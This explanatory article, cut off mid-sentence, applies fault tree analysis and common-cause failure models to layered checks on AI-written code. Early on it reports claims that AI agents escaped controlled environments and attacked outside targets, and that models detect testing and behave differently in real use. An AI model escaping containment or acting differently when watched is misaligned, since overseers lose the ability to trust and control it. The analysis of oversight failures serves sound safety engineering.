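# Layered verification of AI systems: fault tree analysis and common-cause failure

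## Layered checks on AI systems and what a fault tree is

Layered verification means passing an AI system's output through several checks before anyone relies on it. The idea is that a fault causes harm only if every check misses it. Developers use layered checks on AI-written code, chatbot answers and the actions of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a browser. Fault tree analysis is an engineering method for working out how layered checks like these can fail and how likely that is. It dates from the 1960s, and engineers use it on aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical plants. The analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it.

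Layering checks is attractive largely because several weak checks seem to combine into a strong one. If each of five checks misses one serious defect in ten, multiplying their miss rates gives a combined rate of one in 100,000. This calculation is valid only if the checks fail independently of one another, which is doubtful for AI checks.

In October 2026 David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *The Atlantic* that leading AI laboratories should operate as aviation and nuclear power do. Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he wants redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that an inevitable human error "does not open a door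 to disaster". He cited incidents since the start of the summer in which AI agents had escaped their controlled environments and attacked outside targets. He also warned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use. This matters for any calculation of failure, because the probabilities used usually come from tests.

Nuclear plants have redundant pumps and valves, and the nuclear industry also tries to estimate how likely these parts are to fail together. Fault trees are one of its tools for this. A laboratory that copies the redundancy without making the estimate has copied only the easier part of the practice.

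### Five checks on one code change

Suppose an AI agent writes a change to a piece of software. A serious defect in the change might, for instance, let one customer read another customer's invoices. Before release the change has to pass five checks:

1. a set of tests that an AI system wrote;
2. a static analyser, which is a program that scans source code for known patterns of error without running it;
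3. a reviewing model of the same family as the author, meaning a model from the same developer with much the same training;
4. a reviewing model of another family;
5. a human reviewer.

Each of the five checks misses 10% of serious defects, a round number chosen for the example, not a measurement. Engineers call this the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a check misses a case it should stop. Only changes with a serious defect count as demands, so the 10% and the one in 100,000 are both shares of defective changes. If the agent put a serious defect into one change in 50, and the checks failed independently, one change in five million would carry a serious defect past all five.

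### Blocking and voting

A barrier is a check that can by itself stop a harmful output. In the five-check example, every check is a barrier because an objection from any one of them holds the change back, so a defect gets through only if all five miss it.

Panels of AI judges often decide by majority vote instead of giving each judge a veto. A panel of five then passes a defective change if at least three members miss the defect. If each member independently misses 10% of serious defects, the panel passes about one in 117, compared with one in 100,000 when any member can block the change. The checks are identical in both cases, so the difference, a factor of more than 800, comes entirely from the rule for combining them.

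People choose majority voting because it reduces false alarms. If each check wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, again independently, a row of five barriers holds up about 23% of all sound changes, while a majority vote holds up roughly one in 860. A team that finds nearly a quarter of its good work stuck in review will be tempted to loosen the rule, and the change may not show on the pipeline diagram. For example, the human reviewer might gain the right to dismiss warnings from the static analyser and both reviewing models, which would make those three checks advisory. If the reviewer dismisses all their warnings, only the tests and the reviewer's own reading remain as barriers, and the same optimistic multiplication gives one missed defect in 100. Before counting layers, it is therefore worth asking whether each check's objection actually stops a change.

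### Top event, gates and cut sets

The standard vocabulary for drawing such an arrangement comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a body that writes international standards for electrical and electronic technology. IEC's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2006), usually known by its number, IEC 61025, describes a fault tree as an organised picture of the conditions that cause or contribute to one defined outcome. That outcome is the top event. The analyst fixes it beforehand and draws the rest of the tree beneath it. For the five checks the tree is small:

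```
TOP EVENT: a serious defect passes all five checks
  |
 AND gate (every event below must occur)
  |-- T: the AI-written tests miss it
  |-- S: the static analyser misses it
  |-- M: the same-family model misses it
  |-- N: the other-family model misses it
  |-- H: the human reviewer misses it
```

A gate is the symbol that links an event to the events below it. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while an OR gate requires only one of them. T, S, M, N and H are basic events here, meaning the analyst gives each a probability and does not break it down further.

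The analyst could break any of these events down further. The human reviewer might miss the defect because they never opened the file, or because they read the faulty lines and did not recognise the fault. H would then become an intermediate event with an OR gate beneath it and two basic events beneath the gate. How far to go depends on what the analyst knows. IEC uses the term "undeveloped event" for an event that the analyst does not break down for lack of detailed information, and its example is a commercial off-the-shelf component. A reviewing model that a company rents through a vendor's interface fits that description rather well.

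The analyst uses the finished tree to find its cut sets, which are groups of events that together cause the top event. A cut set is minimal if removing any one of its events leaves a group that no longer causes the top event. The tree above has exactly one minimal cut set, {T, S, M, N, H}. If the human's miss has two possible causes, there are two minimal cut sets, each with five members. For the majority vote, a voting gate replaces the AND gate. Its output occurs when any three of its five inputs occur, so the tree has ten minimal cut sets with three members each. Voting is weaker against missed defects because more combinations of events lead to failure, and each combination requires fewer events.

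Short cut sets deserve attention first. A minimal cut set with only one member is a single point failure, an event that causes the top event on its own. IEC recommends using two methods to look for these. Fault tree analysis works down from the unwanted outcome, while failure modes and effects analysis works up from the components, with the analyst asking what would happen if each one failed. Any single failure that leads to the top event in the upward analysis must also appear as a single point failure in the tree, and vice versa. If the two lists disagree, one of the analyses is incomplete. IEC notes that the comparison is more valuable when the two analyses are done separately.

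### Independence and common-cause failure

Two barriers are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. If the static analyser and the human are independent, the human is equally likely to miss a particular defect whether or not the analyser missed it. A common-cause failure occurs when two or more barriers fail because of one shared cause.

The usual illustrations are physical, such as a plant with two cooling pumps, either of which can cool it alone. If each pump fails to start on one demand in 100, and every failure comes from independent wear in the pump's own motor, both fail together on about one demand in 10,000. If every failure instead comes from a power supply the pumps share, each pump still fails on one demand in 100, so testing either pump alone would give the same result. But both now fail together on one demand in 100, and the second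 pump adds no protection. Real installations fall between these extremes. A common measure of where they fall is the beta factor, the share of a barrier's failure probability that comes from causes that also defeat the other barriers.

IEC gives the example of a printed circuit board that flexes and shorts several ceramic capacitors at once. The capacitors may serve different functions, and a reader of the circuit diagram would see no connection between them. The standard lists such shared causes among the things a fault tree should help identify, because they can cancel the benefit of redundancy.

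In the five-check example, the counterpart of the shared power supply could be the written specification. Suppose it mistakenly grants every customer access to all invoices. The agent builds what the specification asks for, and the AI-written tests confirm that it works. The static analyser finds no known error pattern, since the code is technically clean. Both reviewing models and the human compare the code with the specification and find that they match. Call this event W. Each check can now miss a defect for a reason of its own or because of W, so there is an OR gate above each pair of reasons:

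(T or W) and (S or W) and (M or W) and (N or W) and (H or W)

Here T, S and the other letters stand for misses from a check's own causes. By the ordinary rules of logic the whole expression reduces to

W or (T and S and M and N and H)

and the tree has two minimal cut sets. One is the familiar set of five. The other is {W} alone, a single point failure. From here on, extra checks that work from the same specification achieve very little. They lengthen the set of five and leave {W} as it was, and the top event can never be rarer than W itself.

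IEC calls an event that feeds into several places in a tree a repeated event, and the tree's accuracy depends on the analyst knowing which events repeat. Separate basic events can also share a cause that the notation doesn't show. For example, two reviewing models appear as separate basic events, M and N, whatever their training has in common.

### What IEC 61025 provides

Fault tree analysis began at Bell Laboratories in 1962, in work on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models use fault trees to diagnose malfunctions, describes the original method as a qualitative design aid that Boeing then adopted and formalised. Accidents later did much to spread its use. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says the agency avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the loss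 of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, because an early calculation had given an unacceptably low probability of mission success. The nuclear industry turned to probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA came to regard it as the leading technical source on the subject.

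IEC 61025 is a standard for any industry. It covers how to construct the tree, including setting the scope, getting to know the system, developing the events and labelling them consistently. It distinguishes qualitative analysis, which finds the minimal cut sets and can stop there, from quantitative analysis, which assigns probabilities to the basic events and calculates the probability of the top event. A closing clause covers the report the analyst should write.

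The second edition of IEC 61025 is still in force. IEC's catalogue gives its publication date as 13 December 2006 and its stability date as 2029, which means the responsible committee, IEC TC 56, intends to leave the text unchanged until then. A third edition is in preparation. IEC circulated a full draft for a vote in September 2023, and in November 2025 TC 56 still listed the standard among its working group's unfinished business. The record for the European counterpart of that draft, CENELEC's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2023), ends with a decision to drop the project, completed in February 2026. BSI, the British standards body, released a new draft for comment, *BS EN IEC 61025 Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2026), on 31 July 2026.

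The 2023 draft has no standing as a reference, but it is more explicit than the 2006 text about independence. SIST's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* (2023), the Slovenian standards institute's copy of the draft, uses the term "static fault tree" only for trees whose bottom events can reasonably be assumed to be independent and to have constant probabilities. Where events interact over time and independence can't reasonably be assumed, it uses the term "dynamic fault tree" and different methods. Anyone who draws the five checks under a plain AND gate and multiplies their failure probabilities is therefore assuming that the checks fail independently and with constant probabilities, whether or not the report mentions it.

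Following the standard does not establish that claim or show that the numbers are right. IEC describes its publications as recommendations, provides no mark of approval and accepts no responsibility for how people use them. Under IEC 61025, quantitative analysis can be used "when the probabilities of primary events are known", primary events being those at the bottom of the tree, but the notation does not show whether they are known. An analyst could follow every clause, enter 10% five times, report one in 100,000, and be wrong by a factor of a thousand because the 10% came from easy test cases or because the checks miss the same defects. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, IEC suggests staying with qualitative analysis and giving each event a verbal label such as "highly probable" or "remote probability". A tree of the five checks labelled this way would give no figure for the top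 event, but it would still show {W} as a minimal cut set on its own.

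## Calculating the probability that every check fails

To calculate a probability from a fault tree, the analyst writes the tree as a logical expression, reduces it to minimal cut sets, assigns each cut set a probability and combines these probabilities. For the five checks, this takes a few lines. Large trees need software; NASA mentions some with more than a million minimal cut sets.

### Writing and reducing the expression

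The tree in the previous section concerned only changes that already contained a serious defect. A team usually wants to know the risk per change, so let D be the event that a change contains a serious defect. T, S, M, N and H still stand for a miss by the tests, the static analyser, the same-family model, the other-family model and the human. The top event is now the release of a serious defect, and its expression is

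D and T and S and M and N and H

*PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a query language for fault trees, defines cut sets through a "structure function". Each basic event has the value 1 if it has occurred and 0 if it hasn't, and the function turns a list of these values into a 1 or a 0 for the top event. The lists that give 1 are the cut sets. Of the 64 possible lists for the six events here, only the list with six ones gives 1, so the expression is already a minimal cut set and needs no reduction.

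Reduction matters when a basic event appears in more than one branch. Take only the analyser and the human, and bring back W, the mistaken specification that leads both of them to pass the defect. The expression for a joint miss is (S or W) and (H or W). Multiplying out the brackets gives

(S and H) or (S and W) or (W and H) or (W and W)

"W and W" is W, since the specification is either wrong or not. "S and W" and "W and H" can be dropped, because W is enough by itself. This leaves W or (S and H).

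Now suppose W occurs for 1% of serious defects, and each check's own failures bring its total miss rate to 10%. Someone who multiplies before reducing enters 10% for each bracket and gets 1% for the two checks. The correct figure is about 1.8%, because {W} alone contributes 1% and the checks' separate failures contribute the rest. With all five checks, the unreduced product is one in 100,000 but the correct figure is still just over 1%, so the mistake understates the risk by a factor of about a thousand.

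Software does the reduction automatically, but only if the repeated event has the same name everywhere. NASA warns that a single failure entered under two names beneath an AND gate is treated as a double failure. In a checking pipeline, one engineer could easily write "requirement ambiguous" under the tests while another writes "specification wrong" under the human, with both referring to the same document. NASA advises agreeing on a naming scheme before drawing the tree, because renaming events in a finished tree is difficult and tends to introduce errors.

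### The gate formulas

For two events A and B, the formulas are

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B in cases where A has occurred. Both are always true. In practice analysts use shortcuts. At an AND gate they replace P(B | A) with P(B) and multiply, which is correct if the events are independent. At an OR gate they drop the last term and add.

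The OR shortcut never underestimates the true probability, however A and B are related, and NASA calls the sum a conservative estimate "in all cases". The overestimate is also limited. If five causes each have a probability of 10%, the sum is 50% and the true probability is at least 10%, so the sum is at most five times too high.

Multiplying miss rates at an AND gate underestimates the probability that every check fails if a miss by one check makes a miss by the next more likely. In the extreme case, the second check misses every defect that the first one misses, so the probability that both miss is the first check's miss rate. Five checks that each miss 10% of serious defects could all miss the same 10%, which is ten thousand times the product, 0.001%. The product can also be too high, for instance if a team chose its second check specifically to catch what the first one misses. The individual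 miss rates don't show which case applies. A later section covers what can be said about joint failure without assuming independence.

For five checks, the full AND formula multiplies the first check's miss rate by the second's among defects the first missed, then by the third's among defects the first two missed, and so on. The table shows the result when each check still misses 10% of all serious defects, but every check after the first misses more than 10% of the defects that all the earlier checks missed.

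| Miss rate of each later check on defects the earlier ones missed | Share of serious defects that pass all five |
|---|---|
| 10% (independence) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 6,250 |
| 30% | about 1 in 1,230 |
| 50% | 1 in 160 |
| 100% | 1 in 10 |

A defect that has got past four checks is probably harder to spot than the average defect, so the lower rows are plausible.

### Independence as a stated premise

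Analysts often multiply the input probabilities of an AND gate without stating that the inputs must be independent. A theorem prover such as HOL4 prevents this omission because it accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from definitions and stated assumptions. Ahmed and Hasan (2015), in *Towards Formal Fault Tree Analysis using Theorem Proving*, used HOL4 to prove the standard gate formulas, which took about 200 hours and 4,000 lines of proof script. Their theorem for the AND gate states that the probability of the output equals the product of the input probabilities, given a valid probability space and two or more failure events that are all mutually independent.

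The product formula for an OR gate, which is one minus the product of the probabilities that each event does not occur, also assumes independence. The inclusion-exclusion theorem, which extends the OR formula given earlier to any number of events, does not formally assume it. But the theorem is of limited help when events aren't independent, because it requires the joint probability of every combination of events. As with the AND gate, those joint probabilities can't be calculated without more information.

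Ahmed and Hasan (2016), in *Formalization of Fault Trees in Higher-order Logic*, stress that mutual independence is much stronger than pairwise independence, which concerns only two events at a time. For five checks, mutual independence requires 26 separate equations to hold, one for every group of two or more checks. Suppose each check misses 10% of serious defects and any two checks both miss 1%, exactly as independence predicts, but it is the same 1% for every pair. Then all five checks miss that 1%. A team that compared its checks only in pairs would find nothing wrong, but its estimate of one in 100,000 for the chance that all five miss a defect would be too low by a factor of a thousand.

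Nicoletti and colleagues instead build independence into their definitions. They calculate the probability of each list of ones and zeros by multiplying one probability for each basic event, so anyone who uses their logic assumes the basic events are independent. The usual remedy is to draw shared causes, like W, as separate events, which makes independence a more reasonable assumption for whatever remains. Common-cause models do this systematically.

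### Combining the cut sets

The top event occurs if at least one minimal cut set occurs. Inclusion-exclusion gives its exact probability by adding the probabilities of the single cut sets, subtracting the probabilities that each pair occurs together, adding those for each triple, and so on. This sum has 2^q − 1 terms for q cut sets. The majority vote in the previous section has ten minimal cut sets and therefore 1,023 terms, while 30 cut sets would produce more than a billion.

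Most software therefore uses an approximation. The simplest is the sum over cut sets, or rare-event approximation:

P(top) ≈ P(M1) + P(M2) + … + P(Mq)

M1 to Mq are the minimal cut sets, and each one's probability is the product of its basic events. Another common choice is the minimal-cut upper bound:

P(top) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(M1)) × (1 − P(M2)) × … × (1 − P(Mq))

The minimal-cut upper bound would be exact if the cut sets were independent. PTC's *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods*, a help page from a software vendor, works through a tree whose three cut sets have probabilities of 10%, 5% and 6%. The exact answer is 18.55%, the minimal-cut upper bound is 19.63% and the sum of the three probabilities is 21%.

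The bound comes out too high because cut sets usually overlap. If two cut sets share an event, the occurrence of one makes the other more likely, so they occur together more often than independence would predict. The formula subtracts too little for these joint occurrences and partly counts the shared event twice (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2026, *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*). In the majority vote, {T, S, M} and {T, S, N} share T and S. Once the first has occurred, the second needs only a miss by N, which has a probability of 10%, instead of three misses with a combined probability of 0.1%.

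For the vote as a whole, the sum gives 1%, the minimal-cut upper bound gives 0.996% and the exact figure is 0.856%. The sum is about 17% too high, but would be only about 1.5% too high if each judge missed 1% of defects. NASA expects an error of no more than 10% when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1, and recommends a more accurate method when the cut sets add up to more than 0.1. *Cut Set Analysis* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the US Electric Power Research Institute, describes the double counting as very small for failure probabilities below one in 1,000 and possibly significant when events above 0.1 appear in many cut sets. A check that misses one defect in ten has a failure probability of 0.1, which is close to where the double counting starts to matter.

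The minimal-cut upper bound also requires the tree to be coherent, meaning that an additional failure never prevents the top event. According to the 2023 draft from IEC, minimal cut sets are not a valid concept for a non-coherent tree, and the analyst needs a more general one, the prime implicant. Code review can produce a non-coherent tree. If the static analyser misses a defect but also raises a false warning about a harmless line, this second failure sends the change back for a rewrite, which may remove the defect.

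The other condition is that no events in the tree rule each other out. The two causes given earlier for a human reviewer's miss, an unopened file and an unrecognised fault, can't both apply to the same defect. If each has a probability of 5%, the probability that one of them occurs is exactly 10%. The minimal-cut formula gives 9.75%, which is too low to be an upper bound. The plain sum is still an upper bound in such cases.

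When a fault tree report calls its result conservative, it matters which step is conservative. Adding the cut set probabilities gives an upper bound on the probability of the top event only if each one is correct or too high. These probabilities are products from AND gates, and they are too low if the checks tend to fail together. Using an upper bound for the sum does not correct that error.

For large trees, software often discards cut sets with probabilities below a cutoff (NASA gives one in a trillion as an example). This lowers the total, while double counting raises it. Weglian notes that the total passes the true probability at some point as cut sets are added, but there is no way to determine when.

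### The five checks, and a way around them

If 2% of changes contain a serious defect and the five checks fail independently, the share of all changes that have a serious defect that passes every check is 0.02 × 0.1^5 = 0.0000002, or one in five million, as in the previous section. A company that makes 50,000 changes a year would expect one such release in a century.

Most pipelines have some way around the checks. An engineer may use an emergency procedure to repair an outage at night, or a misconfigured rule may exempt a folder from review. Let B be the event that a change skips all five checks, and suppose this happens to one change in 1,000. The expression becomes

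D and (B or (T and S and M and N and H))

and it reduces to two minimal cut sets:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability per change |
|---|---|---|
| {D, B} | 0.02 × 0.001 | 2 in 100,000 |
| {D, T, S, M, N, H} | 0.02 × 0.1^5 | 2 in 10 million |
| Sum | | 2.02 in 100,000 |

The bypass contributes a hundred times as much as the five checks failing together. At 50,000 changes a year, the company should now expect to release about one serious defect every year.

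The binary decision diagram, an exact method, gives almost the same answer. It branches on one event at a time, so that no two paths to failure can both occur. The two paths here are a defective change that skips the checks and a defective change that goes through all five and passes. Their probabilities are 0.02 × 0.001 and 0.02 × 0.999 × 0.00001, which add up to 2.01998 in 100,000. The result is exact only in that it counts nothing twice, and it still multiplies the miss rates as if they were independent.

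The cut set {D, B} also comes from an AND gate, and there is good reason to doubt that D and B are independent, because changes that skip review are often hurried repairs. If 1 in 10 of them has a serious defect, instead of 1 in 50, the bypass contributes 1 in 10,000, five times the figure in the table.

NASA warns that a probability of one in a billion or lower is "fictitious" and generally means only that the analyst has missed the more likely ways for the top event to occur. Increasing the five-check branch to eight independent checks would bring its calculated probability below that level, but the bypass would remain.

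### What each extra layer costs

Adding checks also holds up more changes that are sound. If five checks each wrongly object to 5% of sound changes, independently of one another, together they hold up 1 − 0.95^5 of them, the 23% given earlier. The next table compares this drawback with the benefit for different numbers of checks, with the bypass included.

| Number of checks | Serious defects released per million changes | Sound changes held up |
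|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,018 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 220 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 40 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 22 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 20.2 | 22.6% |
| 6 | 20.0 | 26.5% |

The first three checks provide nearly all of the reduction in risk. The fifth prevents about two unsound releases per million changes and delays some 40,000 more sound ones. With five checks, about eleven in twelve delayed changes are sound, so engineers will look for exceptions. If the extra delay raised the share of changes that skip review from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the risk would nearly double, and no sixth check could offset the increase.

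One objection is enough to delay a sound change, so the delay is a top event with an OR gate beneath it. Adding the five checks' false rejection rates of 5% each gives an upper bound of 25% on the probability of delay, however dependent the checks are. If all five objected to the same sound changes, the probability would be only 5%. Checks that behave alike delay fewer sound changes, so a pipeline that is pleasant to work with may have checks that largely duplicate each other.

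### Ranking the events by importance

An importance measure shows how much each basic event matters to the top event. A common one is Fussell-Vesely importance, which Weglian defines as

FV = (P_B − P_0) / P_B

P_B is the top event's probability with all inputs at their normal values, and P_0 is the top event's probability when the analyst sets the chosen event's probability to zero. The result is the share of the risk that involves the chosen event.

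For the tree with the bypass, P_B is 2.02 in 100,000. If no change could skip the checks, this would fall to 2 in 10 million, so the importance of B is 99%. If the human reviewer never missed a defect, it would fall only to 2 in 100,000, so the importance of H is 1%. Each of the other four checks also has an importance of 1%. The importance of D is 100% because nothing can go wrong without a defect. These figures add up to more than 100% because each cut set counts towards the importance of all its members.

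On these figures, the team should work on the bypass rather than the reviewers. NASA reports similarly lopsided results in many past analyses, with fewer than 20% of the basic events accounting for more than 90% of the top event's probability. The scores often differ by orders of magnitude, and NASA argues that the ranking then generally doesn't depend on precise data.

But the ranking depends on having the right events in the tree. If the analyst puts the mistaken specification (W) back, still assuming it causes 1% of serious defects, it contributes about 2 in 10,000, ten times as much as the bypass (B). W then has an importance of about 91%, and B falls to 9%. A team that had relied on the first ranking would have put its effort into closing the bypass, which accounts for less than a tenth of the risk.

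### Carrying uncertainty to the top event

None of the input probabilities is exact. The simplest way to see how much this matters is to change one input at a time and recalculate, which is called a sensitivity analysis. Doubling the bypass rate nearly doubles the result, while doubling the human's miss rate raises it by about 1%. The bypass rate is therefore the input to measure first, and a team may be able to do so directly from its release records.

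An uncertainty analysis varies all the inputs together. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution over its plausible values. In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer draws a value from every distribution, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this many times. The results show a range for that probability as well as a central value. SAPHIRE, the fault tree software documented by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), offers Monte Carlo sampling and Latin hypercube sampling, a variant that spreads the draws more evenly.

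The range is much wider if the estimates share the same error. Suppose the best estimate of each check's miss rate is 10%, with a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 5% and 20%, and a lognormal distribution, which treats halving and doubling as equally likely. If the five estimates err independently, some errors cancel, and the 90% range for the probability that all five checks miss is about one in 470,000 to one in 21,000. But if the team measured every check on the same test cases, and those cases were easier than real defects, all five estimates are too low. To represent a shared error like this, the computer draws one error and applies it to all five estimates, which widens the range to about one in 3.2 million to one in 3,100.

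NASA distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from limited samples, from tolerance uncertainty, which comes from using data from a different application. In NASA's view, tolerance uncertainty is often much larger, yet the ranges in many databases cover only statistical uncertainty. The same problem arises when a reviewing model's miss rate is measured on a public set of planted bugs. With enough bugs, the statistical range becomes very narrow, even if the model misses a far larger share of the bugs in the company's own code.

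Every run of such a simulation multiplies the five miss rates. The spread of results therefore reflects errors in the rates, including errors shared by several rates, but not the possibility that the checks miss the same defects. To include that possibility, the analyst has to change the fault tree, for example by adding W and giving its probability a range too.

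## Common-cause failure models and how their parameters are estimated

An analyst can add a shared cause such as W, the mistaken specification, to a fault tree only after thinking of it. The five checks may also fail together for reasons nobody has listed, and leaving those reasons out of the tree in effect gives them a probability of zero. Engineers use common-cause failure models to estimate the probability of these joint failures.

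### Explicit and implicit modelling

In explicit modelling, the analyst gives a known shared cause its own basic event, as with W. In implicit modelling, the analyst adds a single event for all the remaining shared causes and sets its probability with a parameter. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, describes the implicit approach as useful for causes that can't be observed in individual components, such as weaknesses in design or operating practice.

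Where explicit modelling is possible, it is more informative than a parameter because it identifies causes a team can fix. If W dominates the result, for example, the team should improve its specifications. A parameter indicates how much risk comes from shared causes without identifying them.

Nuclear engineers face the same choice with digital control systems. If one controller operates several pumps, its failure can disable them all. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends modelling this dependency explicitly and distinguishes it from redundant copies of software failing together, which fits the usual definition of common-cause failure.

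A code-checking pipeline can contain both kinds of dependency. Suppose one service sends the changed files to both reviewing models and truncates long files. The analyst can include the truncation as an event under both M and N, and estimate its probability from the lengths of past files. But if the two models overlook the same kind of bug because they had similar training, the analyst has no such record, and a parameter may be the only practical option.

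An analyst who uses both methods has to count each shared cause only once. Suppose past records show that 10% of each check's misses have a shared cause, and that half of those come from bad specifications. If the analyst draws the bad specification as its own event, W, the parameter for the remaining shared causes should drop to 5%. Leaving it at 10% would count specification errors twice.

### The beta-factor model

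The most widely adopted implicit method in the nuclear, railway and process industries, according to Govardhan Rao, is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that a barrier misses a serious defect for any reason. The model splits Q into two parts:

shared part = β × Q

independent part = (1 − β) × Q

Here β is the beta factor, the shared fraction of Q. The model assumes that a shared cause always defeats every barrier in the group. All n barriers therefore fail if the shared cause occurs or if each barrier fails separately. The tree has the same shape as the one with W, with two minimal cut sets, and for n identical barriers the sum of their probabilities is

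P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n

In the five-check example Q is 10%. If β is also 10%, the shared part is 1% and the independent part is 9%.

| Number of checks | Defects that pass all checks, if independent | Defects that pass all checks, with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

With five checks the result is about 1%, a thousand times the figure for independent checks. The earlier example, in which a mistaken specification was behind 1% of serious defects, gave the same result because the arithmetic is the same. Adding more checks can't bring the figure below βQ, which is 1% here. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) derives the same kind of floor for AI systems that audit other AI systems.

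If beta, the fraction of a check's misses that have a shared cause, were more than about one in 10,000, the true figure would be more than twice the estimated one in 100,000. To claim with 95% confidence that beta is no higher than this, a team would have to trace the causes of some 30,000 misses and find none that were shared.

The beta factor also removes most of the difference between blocking and voting. With independent checks, a majority vote among the five lets through more than 800 times as many serious defects as five barriers. With a beta of 10%, the vote lets through about 1.6% of serious defects and the barriers let through 1.0%, because most failures under both rules now come from causes that defeat all five checks.

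Because beta is a ratio, it can change even if the shared causes stay the same. Suppose a team halves each check's miss rate from 10% to 5% by removing only independent misses. The shared part is still 1%, so beta rises from 10% to 20%. An analyst who kept the old beta would report a floor of 0.5%, half the true value.

### Shared causes that defeat only some of the checks

When a group has more than two barriers, a shared cause may defeat some of them but not all. For instance, a confusing requirement might mislead both reviewing models while the human still catches the defect. The beta-factor model cannot represent such partial failures, so engineers have developed models with more parameters.

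Suppose a team shows 1,000 serious defects to all five checks. Each check misses 100, which makes 500 misses in total. The team traces every miss to its cause, and if one cause made several checks miss the same defect, it counts those misses as a single event. The results might look like this:

| Checks that one cause defeated | Events | Misses | Share of events (alpha factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
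| 1 | 440 | 440 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.6% |
| Total | 463 | 500 | |

Of the 500 misses, 60 belong to events that defeated at least two checks, so beta is 12%. The beta-factor model then gives a 1.2% probability that all five checks fail together. But a single cause defeated all five checks for only three defects in 1,000, or 0.3%. The model's estimate is four times too high because it counts events that defeated two or three checks as if they had defeated all five.

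The multiple Greek letter model corrects this with one extra parameter for each barrier after the second. Beta is still the share of a check's misses that at least one other check shares. Gamma is the share of those shared misses that extend to at least a third check, delta does the same for a fourth and epsilon for a fifth. In the table, gamma is 30/60, delta is 15/30 and epsilon is 15/15. The probability that one cause defeats all five checks is

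β × γ × δ × ε × Q = 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.003

This is the 0.3% in the counts. If gamma, delta and epsilon were all 1, the model would reduce to the beta-factor model.

The alpha-factor model starts from events instead of individual misses. Ma and colleagues give the formula

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

where m is the number of barriers in the group and n_k is the number of events in which exactly k of them failed from the same cause. In the example, α_5 is 3/463, or about 0.65%. This isn't yet a probability of failure, because it is a share of failure events and not of defects. If every defect goes to every check, the conversion is

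P(one cause defeats all m) = m × α_m × Q / (α_1 + 2α_2 + … + mα_m)

The denominator is the average number of misses per event, 500/463 or 1.08. The result is 5 × 0.0065 × 0.1 / 1.08, which is again 0.3%. The checks can also all fail through a combination of causes, as when one cause defeats three checks and the other two miss the defect separately. Including these combinations raises the total to about 0.31%, about 300 times the figure for independent checks.

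The alpha-factor and Greek letter models give the same answer here because they use the same counts. Ma and colleagues consider it a strength of the alpha-factor model that analysts can calculate its parameters directly from event data.

The binomial failure rate model instead describes how a shared cause acts. A "shock" occurs with some probability, and each barrier then independently fails or survives. Suppose 2% of serious defects involve a confusing requirement, and each check misses half of these. Such defects account for a tenth of each check's misses, the same share that a beta of 10% assigns to shared causes. But all five checks miss only one in 32 of them, so the joint failure probability is about one in 1,600, a sixteenth of the beta-factor result.

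Under these assumptions the risk has no floor, since a sixth check would roughly halve it again. The risk has a floor only if the model includes a "lethal shock", which defeats every barrier with certainty. W is a lethal shock if every check relies on the specification. A team considering another reviewer needs to know which kind of shock is more common, and the beta factor alone doesn't show this.

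### Estimates from nuclear plant records

Nuclear analysts can estimate these parameters from failures at real plants. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause events for the NRC. The NRC's guides, including NUREG/CR-4780 and NUREG/CR-5485, describe the models, and American plants mostly use the alpha-factor or multiple Greek letter model. For Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, analysts have normally used a beta factor set by the Unified Partial Method, as Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014) report in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*.

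To use an event record, an analyst first decides how many components failed. If the record is unclear, the analyst can split the event, for example counting it as 0.7 of a double failure and 0.3 of a single one. These weights form the event's impact vector. The analyst then adjusts events from component groups of a different size from the one being modeled, and combines the counts with a prior, an initial estimate based on a wider pool of data.

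The prior matters most when there are few events. Suppose a type of valve has failed 30 times, never from a shared cause. The raw count gives an α_2 of zero, which is not credible. If the analyst uses a prior equivalent to one shared event in 50, the combined estimate is one in 80, or 1.25%. Most of that estimate comes from the prior, so the choice of pool largely determines it.

For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an α_2 of 1.07% in the general data. In a group of two pumps, that means about one failure event in 93 disables both, which corresponds to a beta of about 2.1%. They also report the figure separately by cause:

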